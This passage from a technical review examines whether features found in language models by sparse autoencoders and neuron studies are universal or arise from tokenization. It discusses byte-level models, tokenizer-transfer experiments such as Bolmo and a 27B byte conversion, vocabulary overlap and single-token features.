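| Learned by H-Net, two levels | 7.0 | 0.743 |
| GPT-2 tokenizer | 4.6 | 0.756 |

Where boundaries fall affects prediction, because groups of six bytes give worse predictions than groups of the same average length that end at spaces. But good prediction does not require one particular segmentation, since learned chunks, space-delimited words and GPT-2 tokens give almost identical results even though they divide text differently.

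Learned units can also differ greatly from ordinary tokens. In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small H-Nets on 18 languages and compared the learned units with those of fixed tokenizers. They describe the overlap with standard subword vocabularies as "very low".

They also tested a subword segmental language model, or SSLM, which accounts for all possible ways to divide a word while it learns to predict text. They scored both models' cuts inside words against known morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Dividing *reaping* into "reap" and "ing" scores 1, "rea" and "ping" scores 0, and "re", "ap" and "ing" scores 0.67 because one of its two cuts is correct. Both models learn their units during training, but they can end up with very different ones. H-Net scored below 0.1 in every language,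 while the SSLM scored between about 0.26 in Telugu and 0.65 in Hindi.

The boundaries that help a model predict text are not necessarily those a linguist would choose. As the SSLM improved, its segments did not always move closer to morphemes. In English, it first split "reaping" into "rea" and "ping" and later into "reap" and "ing", but for one Tamil word, it found the correct division early in training and later settled on an incorrect one.

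Some of these differences follow from the designs. The SSLM cannot form units longer than five characters and starts with a list of 10,000 frequent words, while an H-Net chunk can include several words. H-Net can also split a Tamil letter, which takes three bytes. The models had only two to three million parameters, so their units may not resemble those of larger models. Hwang and colleagues' English H-Nets, which were hundreds of times larger, mostly placed boundaries at spaces.

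Two segmentations can also share many boundaries even when their vocabularies overlap little. If H-Net treats *such as* as one chunk and a tokenizer splits it into two tokens, they share no units for this phrase, but both place boundaries before "such" and after "as". Boundary overlap is a better guide to where a model gathers information, and vocabulary overlap to which strings it treats as units.

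Wang and colleagues found that their own fixed tokenizer and those of Llama, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 place most of their boundaries in the same positions. This supports a central concern of the artifact hypothesis, that features common to subword models may partly reflect shared token boundaries.

However, the agreement between tokenizers is not arbitrary. Wang and colleagues measured the surprisal of each byte under their 1B-parameter byte-level model. They found that 56.6% of bytes had a surprisal below 0.1 bits, while 7.4% had more than 4 bits. For the subword model, with each token's surprisal divided evenly among its bytes, the figures were 16.3% and 2.4%. When they averaged the byte model's surprisal over the span of each subword token, the distribution closely matched that of the subword model. Averaging over fixed groups of four bytes gave a poorer match.

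Tokens tend to combine a byte that is hard to predict with the easy ones that follow it. The byte model never used the tokenizer, so this pattern must come largely from the text. It helps explain why BPE, BLT and H-Net all tend to start units at the beginning of English words. They differ more in whether they split a word and whether they join it to its neighbours. A feature for a whole word is therefore more likely to be independent of the tokenizer than a feature for a particular word piece.

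### From similar groups to similar features

Two models that group text in the same way may still learn different features, because the boundaries determine only where information comes together. Both models could gather information at the end of *cross*, but one might represent the word's spelling there while the other represents only its meaning.

Wang and colleagues trained their byte and subword models on exercises with letters and words, then tested them on tasks such as inserting or swapping letters. The 1B byte model answered 99.6% correctly, compared with 76.4% for the subword model. On swapping letters within a word, they scored 99.6% and 9.6%. Their average scores on 21 question-answering tasks were much closer, at 54.3% and 52.8%. The two models may therefore have similar features for meaning but different ones for spelling. The scores alone cannot show this, because the byte model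 could also retrieve letters from their own positions without representing them at the end of the word.

Wang and colleagues did not train SAEs or probes on either model, and they did not patch individual features, so their experiments do not show how many features of a byte-level model have a counterpart in a subword model. The stable scores after averaging do not show this either, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly after losing many features that the question does not require.

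A direct comparison would need SAEs trained the same way on a byte-level model and a subword model. Researchers could run both models on the same sentences and compare the features active at each word's last byte with those active at its last token. They would also have to check that matching features have the same effect on each model's output.

Positions inside words complicate this comparison. After reading "cro", a byte-level model has to assign probability to the continuations that form *cross*, *crowd*, *crown* and other words. A subword model that reads *cross* as one token has no corresponding position. An SAE trained on all positions of the byte-level model might use much of its dictionary for partial words, and these features would have no match in the subword model. This would lower the match rate even if the two models represented complete words the same way. Training the SAE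 only on the ends of words would avoid the problem, but it would also exclude features that matter only partway through a word.

In BLT and H-Net, the main network has fewer positions, but they do not always line up with words. If a patch runs from the "e" of *George* to the end of *Martin*, its vector has to represent most of a name that a subword model spreads over several tokens. A feature for the name *George* could be absent from that vector because of where the patch began. Comparisons with these models would have to account for patch boundaries, as comparisons between subword models have to account for tokens.

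## Replacing the tokenizer of a trained model

A byte-level model trained from scratch shares no weights with a subword model, so researchers must search for matching features. Tokenizer transfer makes the comparison easier because the model with the new tokenizer starts with the original model's weights. If the middle layers hold features that do not depend on how text is split into tokens, the model should need new input and output layers but little change in between.

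The clearest version of this test freezes the weights of the middle layers during training. If the converted model still works, it must be using the computations those layers already performed. If training changes the middle layers too, a good result is harder to interpret, because new features may have replaced the old ones. Interpreting it then requires knowing how far the weights moved and whether the same training would have changed a copy with the old tokenizer just as much.

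### Bolmo: new layers around a frozen model

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted two subword models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 2 1B and Olmo 3 7B, into byte-level models. It kept the transformer layers and replaced the embedding and output layers with small networks that read and write bytes. As in H-Net, the original transformer layers process one vector per group of bytes.

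The encoder still uses the old vocabulary. Its input at each position is the byte's vector plus the old embedding of the longest token that ends there:

$$e_i = E_{\text{byte}}(x_i) + E_{\text{token}}(x_{\le i})$$

For example, the model adds the old embedding of "quiet" at the "t" of *quiet* if the vocabulary contains that word. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, a larger encoder can generally perform as well without these embeddings, but it makes the model slower.

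In the first stage of training, on 9.8 billion tokens of text, the original transformer layers stayed frozen. The new layers learned to reproduce the old token boundaries, the old probabilities for each token, and the activations that the old embeddings produced. For the activations, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{E} = \lVert M_4(\hat{h}) - M_4(h) \rVert$$

Here $h$ is the sequence of old token embeddings, $\hat{h}$ is the encoder's replacement for it, and $M_4$ is the first four frozen layers. Comparing the activations after four layers worked much better than comparing the embeddings directly. Two vectors can be close and still have different effects on later layers.

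BPE's splits can depend on later text, so the model has to look ahead to reproduce them. Bolmo uses H-Net's boundary formula but compares each byte with the next one instead of the previous one. When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so it predicts each byte together with whether a boundary follows.

After the first stage, the 1B model averaged 55.6% on nine tests, compared with 59.3% for OLMo 2 1B. It reached 57.9% when it used the tokenizer's own boundaries instead of predicted ones. Unchanged transformer layers can therefore work almost as well with a byte encoder as with the original embeddings, which is good evidence that they don't need the original embedding table. The result is weak evidence about whether they need the original segmentation, because the encoder learned to give them nearly the same vectors as before at the same places in the text.

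In these experiments, misplaced token boundaries lowered the model's score. A version of the boundary predictor that could not look ahead was right for 96.0% of bytes instead of 99.2%. Since tokens average about 4.4 bytes, that is roughly one error for every six tokens. The model averaged 42.5% with these boundaries and 58.0% with the tokenizer's. The frozen model evidently depends on receiving text in familiar units, though part of the drop may come from the decoder, which had also seen only correct boundaries in training. OLMo-2-7B, a larger model of the same family, was the least tolerant of random segmentation among the three models in *Broken Tokens?*, so this family may be more sensitive than others.

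### Training the whole of Bolmo

In the second stage, Minixhofer and colleagues trained all the weights on another 39.3 billion tokens. They still trained the model to reproduce the old boundaries. As a control, they gave Olmo 3 7B the same extra training with its original tokenizer.

| Tests | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 7B after the same training | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters within words | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
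| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Other questions and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

The mathematics score fell by 6.4 points after the conversion to bytes, but it also fell by 5.5 points in the control, which had only further training. In each of the six groups, the conversion lowered the score by at most about one point more than the control.

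Minixhofer and colleagues give no measure of how far the transformer layers moved in this stage. A different experiment suggests that they stayed compatible with the original ones. Another version of Olmo 3 had received reinforcement learning to follow instructions. For each transformer layer, the experimenters took the difference between that version's weights and the base model's, and added it to Bolmo:

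$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Bolmo}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Bolmo's score rose from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. A change learned with subword tokens therefore had almost the same effect in a model that reads bytes, which would be unlikely if the second stage had reorganised the layers. This result covers only one benchmark and one kind of training. The method also requires the instruction-trained layers to work with the base model's embeddings, which they did in many but not all of the models checked.

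Bolmo groups bytes at the old token boundaries, so its transformer layers still process about one vector per old token. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained versions with longer groups, and performance declined gradually as the groups grew. But they made these groups by merging neighbouring tokens, so every group still began and ended at an old token boundary.

### A 27B model with one position per byte

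In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed the grouping of bytes into longer tokens from Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 64 layers and an original vocabulary of 248,320 entries. Its tokenizer is a byte-level BPE, so the vocabulary already contained all 256 single bytes. They kept these and a few special symbols, deleted every longer token, and padded the vocabulary to 384 entries. The converted model has no separate encoder or decoder, so every byte passes through all 64 layers.

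The paper describes the backbone (the layers between the embedding and the output) as untouched. This applies to its architecture and to the step that shrank the vocabulary. But Zhang and colleagues then trained all the weights of the language model, freezing only the part that processes images. In describing the training, they don't report how much the weights changed.

Training used 7.08 gigabytes of text, mostly Wikipedia articles and dialogues generated by the original model, and the model learned to predict 4.77 gigabytes of it. Training took about 1,430 GPU-hours, and generating dialogues locally took about 760 more. Bolmo 7B was trained on roughly thirty times as many bytes, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that the two runs needed computation of the same order of magnitude, because their model is larger and runs in full on every byte. The converted model is also slow, generating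 Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed.

The model needed 4.43 bits per byte to predict English text immediately after the vocabulary was cut, but 0.58 after 100 training steps, about the same as the original model's 0.587. At that stage's average rate, 100 steps cover about 55 megabytes of text, less than 1% of the total. The model can hardly have relearned English from so little text, so it must have reused most of what its layers already computed.

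This supports the independence hypothesis, although English bytes were not entirely new to the model. Its old vocabulary already included them, and *Broken Tokens?* found that an earlier Qwen model performed well on text split into characters. Some of the fast recovery may have come from the output layer learning to predict bytes. The exact comparison with the original also favours the converted model, because the test text resembles the converted model's training data.

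Chinese took much longer. Loss started at 3.02 bits per byte, was still 2.02 after 100 steps, and fell below the original model's 0.778 only in the second of two training stages. In Chinese Wikipedia, 64% of the old tokens are single characters. The converted model has to assemble each common character from three bytes, while the original almost never read a Chinese character as separate bytes.

Between the two stages, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for the Chinese equivalents of twelve English technical terms, such as *gradient descent*, and it gave none correctly. When they asked about the same terms in English and required an answer in Chinese, it got eleven right. They conclude that the model still had the concepts but had lost their connection to the Chinese words. By 3,000 steps into the second stage, it gave all twelve Chinese equivalents correctly. The test covered only twelve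 terms and the answers were judged by hand, so the results are mainly illustrative.

The table gives the final scores when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Test | Original | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 76.2 |
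| C-Eval (Chinese examinations) | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| Swapping Chinese characters | 48.5 | 91.5 |
| Pronunciation of a Chinese character | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Number of strokes in a character | 63.0 | 47.0 |
| Choosing a character with the same sound | 96.5 | 57.5 |

The differences on MMLU-Pro, mathematics and code are within statistical uncertainty. Knowledge about single characters declined far more, even though the training data included a dictionary that gave their pronunciations. Letting the model reason before answering did not restore this knowledge, and it gave the correct number of strokes for only 34% of characters, compared with 69% for the original model.

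These losses fit the artifact hypothesis for a narrow class of features. When a character had its own token, the original model could attach the character's sound and stroke count to that token's vector. Deleting the token removed the vector, and the three bytes that replaced it had no such associations. However, Zhang and colleagues did not run a control in which the original model received the same training with its old tokenizer, so ordinary forgetting could account for some of the decline.

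The converted model also lost much of its ability in other languages. In a test of 22 languages, it copied a sentence correctly in every one, but could translate and answer questions acceptably in only 11, compared with 21 for the original model. Asked in Hindi for the capital of India, the converted model answered "Hindi". Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the training text, which was entirely Chinese and English. Test scores cannot establish whether the training overwrote the features for Hindi or left them in the middle layers without a working connection from Hindi bytes.

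### Approximate likelihood matching

Zhang and colleagues used the original model only to write training text. Distillation uses it more directly, by training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. In tokenizer transfer, the teacher is the original model and the student is a copy with a new tokenizer. This is difficult because the two models predict tokens from different vocabularies.

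Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, solve this by comparing stretches of text that begin and end at the same place in both segmentations. If the teacher writes *stragglers* as "st", "rag" and "glers", its probability for "st" can be compared with the student's probability for "s" followed by "t". Approximate likelihood matching, or ALM, minimises

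$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ALM}} = \sum_{c} f\big(p_T^{1/\tau} \,\Vert\, p_S^{1/\tau}\big) + f\big(1-p_T^{1/\tau} \,\Vert\, 1-p_S^{1/\tau}\big)$$

The sum runs over the shared stretches $c$. For each one, $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it, and $f$ measures how much they differ. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much weight unlikely stretches receive. The method is approximate because it compares the two models on only two outcomes, that the actual text comes next or that something else does. Comparing the probabilities of every alternative stretch would be impossible.

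For a new subword tokenizer, Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti changed the model only slightly. They used LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The added part had a rank of at most 64, which limited the directions in which it could change the layer's output. With the Qwen2 tokenizer, Llama 3.2 3B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 62.4% to 61.6%. Its middle layers therefore need little adjustment to work with a different subword vocabulary. However, subword tokenizers split text in many of the same places, so the segmentation probably changed only modestly.

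The transfer to bytes needed more. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti trained all the weights, on at most 1.3 billion bytes, which took about a day on 32 of Google's TPU chips. As Bolmo later would, the model added the old embedding of the longest matching token at every byte position. They also added a loss on the hidden states, which are the activations of the residual stream:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \sum_{c} \lVert H_T(c) - \mathrm{proj}(H_S(c)) \rVert$$

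$H_T(c)$ and $H_S(c)$ are the two models' activations in a chosen layer at the end of the stretch $c$, and $\mathrm{proj}$ is a learned linear map between them. MMLU fell to 55.9% with ALM alone and to 57.0% with ALM and ordinary next-token training. In a shorter run, removing the hidden-state loss lowered the score from 56.5% to 52.5%. When the new tokenizer was another subword tokenizer, however, adding the hidden-state loss slightly lowered the average score.

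The benefit for bytes shows that a byte-level model can usefully imitate the original's activations at the ends of tokens, but not that it would arrive at those activations by itself. If researchers found the original's features in this model, the hidden-state loss could be the reason, because it penalises the model for departing from the original's representations.

### Why another 3B transfer lost 21 points

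Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, compared teacher and student byte by byte. They calculated the teacher's probability for a string of bytes $b$ by adding up all the token sequences that could produce it:

$$P_T(b) = \sum_{t \in \mathrm{cover}(b)} \prod_{j} P_T(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

The set $\mathrm{cover}(b)$ contains the token sequences whose text begins with $b$, where only the last token may extend beyond it. For the string "st", it includes the token "st", the pair "s" and "t", and longer tokens such as "str". Dividing the probability of a string by that of the same string without its last byte gives the probability of that byte given the ones before it. Summing over every sequence in the set takes a lot of computation, so Singh and colleagues kept only the most probable ones. They gave the student an extra output layer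 that predicts up to ten bytes at a time and trained it to match the next-byte probabilities. When the student is a subword model, they can remove this layer after training.

The method worked reasonably well for giving Llama 3.2 3B the Qwen2 tokenizer, with its MMLU score falling from 60.5% to 58.3%. Converting the same model to bytes lowered the score to 39.1%, when guessing would give 25%. Four other training methods, including ALM with next-token training, ended between 37.6% and 39.8%, so the byte-level interface did not cause the drop.

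| Conversion to bytes | Grouping of bytes | Transformer layers | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolmo 1B, first stage | Old token boundaries | Frozen | Nine-test average | 59.3 | 55.6 |
| Bolmo 7B, both stages | Old token boundaries | Frozen, then all trained | Science questions | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | All trained | MMLU-Pro | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ALM and next-token training | None | All trained | MMLU | 62.4 | 57.0 |
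| Llama 3.2 3B, byte-level distillation | None | Frozen except for LoRA | MMLU | 60.5 | 39.1 |

Patching cannot explain the contrast between the 27B model and this 3B model, because neither model groups bytes into patches. The models differ in size, training text, amount of training and which weights could change. Singh and colleagues froze the transformer layers, including the MLPs, and added LoRA only to the attention query and value matrices. These matrices affect which positions each position attends to and what information it receives from them.

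The earlier ALM transfer, which used the same base model and training dataset, helps to separate these explanations. It trained all the weights and lost about 5 points instead of 21. Even with next-token training alone, that study reached 51.5% on MMLU, while Singh and colleagues reached 39.0%. Size is therefore not the main reason for the failure. Not training all the weights is a likely one, but the ALM study also added the old token embeddings to the bytes, and the two studies may differ in other training settings. Singh and colleagues suggest that training all the parameters might improve their results.

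The 21-point loss may not count against the independence hypothesis, because the early layers were nearly frozen as well as the middle ones. Busigin and Pinter found that the MLPs in the first few layers do much of the computation that combines tokens into a word. A model that must assemble *quiet* from five bytes probably needs to change those MLPs, which LoRA on the attention modules could not do. A better test would train the first and last layers fully, freeze only the middle ones, and give every byte its own position. Bolmo's first stage comes close, but it groups bytes together, so the frozen layers don't have to process them individually.

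### Features before and after the transfer

None of these four papers appears to measure whether individual features survive. They do not compare SAE features before and after the conversion, test whether a linear probe trained on the original model still works, or transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change what it writes. Zhang and colleagues use "probe" to mean a short set of test questions. Bolmo's transferred weight difference is the closest result, but it concerns a broad change in behaviour.

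Test scores cannot show whether a model's features survived the change of tokenizer. The 27B model lost 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro but 39 points on matching characters by sound, so an almost unchanged average can hide a large loss on one task. A model could also keep its score by using different features to solve the same questions.

Tokenizer transfer would make it unusually simple to measure directly whether features survive. The residual stream of the 27B model has the same 5,120 dimensions before and after the conversion, and the byte model's training began from the original's layers. Researchers could apply an SAE trained on the original to the byte model at the last byte of each word. They could then strengthen a feature in both models and compare the text each generates, using a further-trained copy of the original as the control.

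## How a tokenizer can produce features that look universal

Most evidence for universality comes from comparing separately trained models. These comparisons can find matching features that depend on the tokenizer when the models share a tokenizer, when their tokenizers have many tokens in common, or when researchers keep only the text that both tokenizers split alike. The matches are real, but they don't show that a model with a different segmentation would learn the same features.

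### Models that share a tokenizer

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that recur in five GPT-2 models. The models had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron $i$ in one model, Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron in every other model whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation available after a random rotation of the other model's neurons, since some agreement would appear along almost any set of directions:

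$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m} \right)$$

$M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}$ is the same correlation after the rotation. A neuron counted as universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

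The method correlates neuron activity token by token, so it works only if the models split the text identically. Gurnee and colleagues chose these favourable conditions to get a rough upper limit on the similarity they could expect after larger changes. Their result is a seed baseline, meaning the share of neurons that match when only the random starting point differs, so it cannot show how a new tokenizer would affect that share.

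The neurons that recur across models suggest that a shared tokenizer would contribute a good deal to their apparent universality. The most common kind is the unigram neuron, which is active only when the current token is one particular word or piece of a word. Most unigram neurons are in the first two layers. Some respond differently to the same string depending on whether it is a whole word, the beginning of a longer word or the middle of one. A neuron for "on" in the middle of a word can be active only if the tokenizer makes "on" a separate token there. Other universal neurons track the distance in tokens from the start of the text, so they would respond at different places if the text were split differently.

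Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for plurals, negation, medical text and places in Canada or Japan. These neurons could plausibly form with any tokenizer, but the experiment gives no way to check.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal in later stages, and switching them off made the predictions clearly worse. Those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. The models evidently use these neurons, but neurons that identify single tokens are also most common in the first layer.

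Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, changed the architecture instead of the random seed. They compared Pythia-70M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary. They gave both models the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text, split by the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, because they consider identical input necessary for a valid comparison. For each of 12,288 SAE features from the middle of Mamba, they searched for the Pythia feature active at the most similar set of positions. They conclude that 99.98% of the Mamba features have a strong Pythia counterpart, and that the statistics of language influence what a model learns more than the architecture does.

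The numbers support a much weaker claim. The best Jaccard similarities are between 0.23 and 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold for a strong match at 0.35 after seeing this range. If two features are active equally often, a Jaccard similarity of 0.35 means that each is active at about half of the positions where the other is active. Chance could produce some of these values. A Pythia feature that was active everywhere would have a similarity of 0.38 with any Mamba feature active at 38% of positions, whatever that feature represented. Nagaraj and colleagues leave a comparison with random pairs of features to future work.

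Even much closer matches would not show that the statistics of language were the cause, because the two models also shared a tokenizer. Nagaraj and colleagues mention another group's comparison of Mamba-130M and Pythia, which correlated the activation strengths of SAE features and also found broad agreement. Such correlations normally require both models to split text into the same tokens, too.

Keeping the tokenizer constant is the right way to isolate the effect of a seed or an architecture. But finding a feature in two models that share a tokenizer does not show that every language model would learn it.

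### How much different vocabularies overlap

Using models with different tokenizers weakens this objection but does not remove it. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared how people and more than 40 models group everyday concepts such as birds and furniture. They report that the vocabularies of different model families often overlap by more than 60% once word-start markers are removed. In their data, tokenization did not correlate with the results, so a large overlap does not necessarily distort every comparison.

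Removing the markers matters because tokenizers represent a leading space with different symbols, so the item for *river* after a space can look different in two vocabularies. The percentage also depends on the denominator. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) gives the number of items that Llama 2's vocabulary shares with four others, and *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) gives the number shared by two generations of Qwen. The table adds two percentages calculated from these counts.

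| Vocabularies | Shared items | Share of the smaller vocabulary | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 131,612 | 87% | 49% |
| Llama 2 and Mistral | 24,184 | 76% | 60% |
| Llama 2 and GPT-4o | 13,324 | 42% | 6% |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 9,651 | 30% | 6% |
| Llama 2 and OLMo | 9,580 | 30% | 8% |

The Jaccard similarity is low whenever one vocabulary is much larger than the other, even if the larger one contains much of the smaller one. Three of the Llama 2 figures are still far below the 60% that Shani and colleagues report. One likely reason is that the count did not convert the markers for leading spaces. The sample of shared tokens printed beside the count includes *river*, *world* and *very*, but no tokens with a leading space.

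Tokenizer vocabularies overlap partly because developers copy from existing ones. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the vocabularies of OLMo 2 and Llama 3 are both based on the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o's 200,000-item vocabulary contains most of the items in most of the other vocabularies the paper compares. The multilingual vocabularies of mBERT and M2M-100 overlap less with the others.

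Tokenizers can also become similar without any copying. *How Much is Enough?* (2025) compares tokenizers trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 900 gigabytes. For BPE tokenizers with a vocabulary of 40,960 tokens, the share of tokens in common with this reference rose from about 58% to 97% as the amount of text grew. Two companies that each train BPE on a very large sample of similar web text are therefore likely to get many of the same tokens.

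When two models share a feature, it is hard to tell whether their tokenizers are the cause. Both models may have a feature for *river* because the word is a single token in both vocabularies. But it is a single token because it is common, and a common word is useful to represent however the tokenizer splits it. To separate the effect of tokenization from that of frequency, researchers would need to compare equally common words, some of which are single tokens in both vocabularies and some in only one.

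Counting shared vocabulary items may also understate how similarly two tokenizers split text, since rare items count as much as *the*. The tokenizers that Wang and colleagues compared share most of their token boundaries in running text.

### Comparisons that keep only shared tokens

Comparing two models position by position requires positions that correspond. The simplest solution is to keep only strings that are a single token in every model. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) shows how much this can exclude. The study gives a model one token twice in a row, such as "river river", and records the most probable next token. If this is not "river" again, Vera Zúñiga calls it the token's destination and checks whether other models have the same one. The study measures outputs, not internal features, but a feature study that kept only single-token strings would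 restrict its sample in the same way.

Vera Zúñiga started with 4,090 strings, mainly the 2,000 most frequent words in a sample of the Pile, a large English text collection, each with and without a leading space. Of these strings, 3,471 were single tokens in all of the first twelve models. This agreement is not surprising, because eleven of the models used the vocabulary of either GPT-NeoX or GPT-2. Expanding the comparison to nineteen models with seven kinds of tokenizer reduced the common set only to 3,355. But adding one model with a non-Latin vocabulary of about 30,000 items cut the original set by 96%, from 3,471 strings to 152.

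The candidates were frequent English words, which most large vocabularies contain whole, so the small drop from 3,471 to 3,355 does not mean that the seven kinds of tokenizer split text alike. The list never included rare names, technical terms or word fragments, where tokenizers differ most. The selection also becomes stricter as the tokenizers become more varied, because a string stays in only if all of them treat it the same way. This kind of comparison is therefore least able to detect an effect of segmentation when the segmentations differ most.

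This affects how to read one of the study's main results. Vera Zúñiga tested whether two models are more likely to agree on destinations if they belong to the same family, such as Pythia, or if they use the same tokenizer. A shared family raised average agreement by 0.20 and a shared tokenizer by 0.12. Vera Zúñiga concludes that family is the better predictor, but acknowledges that the two are still partly confounded and that the tokenizer may also contribute.

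Every string in the test was a single token in every model, which probably makes the tokenizer look less important than it is. The comparison of destinations can make it look more important. If one model's most probable next token is "riverbank" and another model splits that word into "river" and "bank", the study counts a disagreement even though both were about to write the same word. The two figures therefore don't isolate the tokenizer's influence.

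### A perfect match on one token

Such a selection can produce a perfect score. In an invented example, models A and B each have a feature that is active when the current token is "river" and at no other time. Researchers run both models on a text of twenty words and count a feature as active on a word if it is active on any of the word's tokens.

| Word | Occurrences | Tokens in A | Tokens in B | Feature in A | Feature in B |
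|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 4 | river | river | active | active |
| riverbank | 2 | river, bank | riverbank | active | inactive |
| all other words | 14 | one per word | one per word | inactive | inactive |

A's feature is active on six words and B's on four of the same six, so their Jaccard similarity is $4/6 \approx 0.67$. If the researchers leave out *riverbank*, on which only A's feature is active, because the tokenizers split it differently, the similarity rises to $4/5 = 0.8$.

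The perfect score shows little more than that both vocabularies contain "river". Two untrained models could also achieve it. Before training, each vocabulary item has its own random vector, and random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The direction of the vector for "river" therefore separates that token from almost all others, even though the model has learned nothing about rivers. Running the same comparison on untrained models would show how much of a match arises without training.

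A third model whose tokenizer splits the word into "riv" and "er" would be more informative. If a feature in this model were active on "er" after "riv" but not at the end of *driver*, the feature would have to respond to the word and not just one token.

### Single-token features in real models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for features of this kind among 3.9 million SAE features from six models. The SAEs came from three families, which differ in their training methods. For each feature, Cho and colleagues listed the 20 tokens with the strongest activations and calculated how far the strongest value $v_1$ exceeded the second, $v_2$:

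$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

They also calculated purity, the share of the 20 places that one token and its variants occupy. To count as single-token, a feature needed a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a token that begins a new word. One feature for *triangle*, with a gap of 0.51 and a purity of 0.91, was also active on *triangles*, *Triangle* and *triangular*. The definition therefore includes features that respond to a small group of related tokens.

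In GPT-2 small, 364 of 294,912 features (0.12%) met all three conditions. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the total for all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. When they dropped the requirement that the token begin a word, the count rose to 4,227, so more than nine in ten features with one dominant token respond to a token that does not begin a word. Some of these tokens may be punctuation, but many are probably word fragments, which are the most likely to be missing from another tokenizer's vocabulary.

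Of the 364 features, 331 (91%) were in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues similarly found unigram neurons mostly in the first two layers. Cho and colleagues report that in Gemma-2-2B, no layer contains more than 6% of the single-token features. This contrast is less informative than it appears, because they used a different method for Gemma. They compared each feature's direction with the token embeddings and kept only features whose gap was in the top 1% for their layer. A layer with 16,384 features could therefore contribute no more than about 164, and layers 1 to 6 each contributed between 131 and 157. This limit spreads the selected features evenly across the layers even if the clearest examples are all in one layer.

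To test whether the models use these features, Cho and colleagues deleted them one at a time by subtracting each feature's contribution from the residual stream. They then measured the change in the logit of the feature's own token. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability for the next token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they deleted other features of similar strength. The direct effect grew with depth. In Gemma-2-2B with Google DeepMind's SAEs, the logit fell by an average of 0.02 after deletions in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. Early deletions disrupted the following layers more.

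The logit falls partly because of how Cho and colleagues chose the features. They selected directions that resemble a token's input vector, and some models, including GPT-2, use the same vectors for input and output. In those models, removing the direction automatically lowers that token's logit. Cho and colleagues therefore added a comparison with features that resembled token embeddings just as closely. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests, so the resemblance does not explain the whole effect.

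The choice of SAE also changes the result. After a deletion in Gemma-2 models, the token stayed within twice its original rank among the candidates in 62 to 71% of cases. In Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, for which a different family of SAEs was available, the figure was 96 to 98%. Cho and colleagues found large differences between SAE families even on the same Gemma models. If a feature matters in one model and seems dispensable in another, the difference could therefore come from the SAEs rather than from the models or their tokenizers.

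Cho and colleagues also looked for counterparts of GPT-2's single-token features in Gemma. They matched features by the similarity of their written explanations and found counterparts for 87 of the 364 (24%). The rate was 33% for names and 14% for function words such as *of*. They interpret this as partial convergence despite Gemma's different tokenizer. But a matching explanation does not show that two features activate on the same text. The result also does not separate words that are whole in both vocabularies from words that Gemma splits, so some or all of the matches could come from shared tokens.

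### Periodic features of numbers

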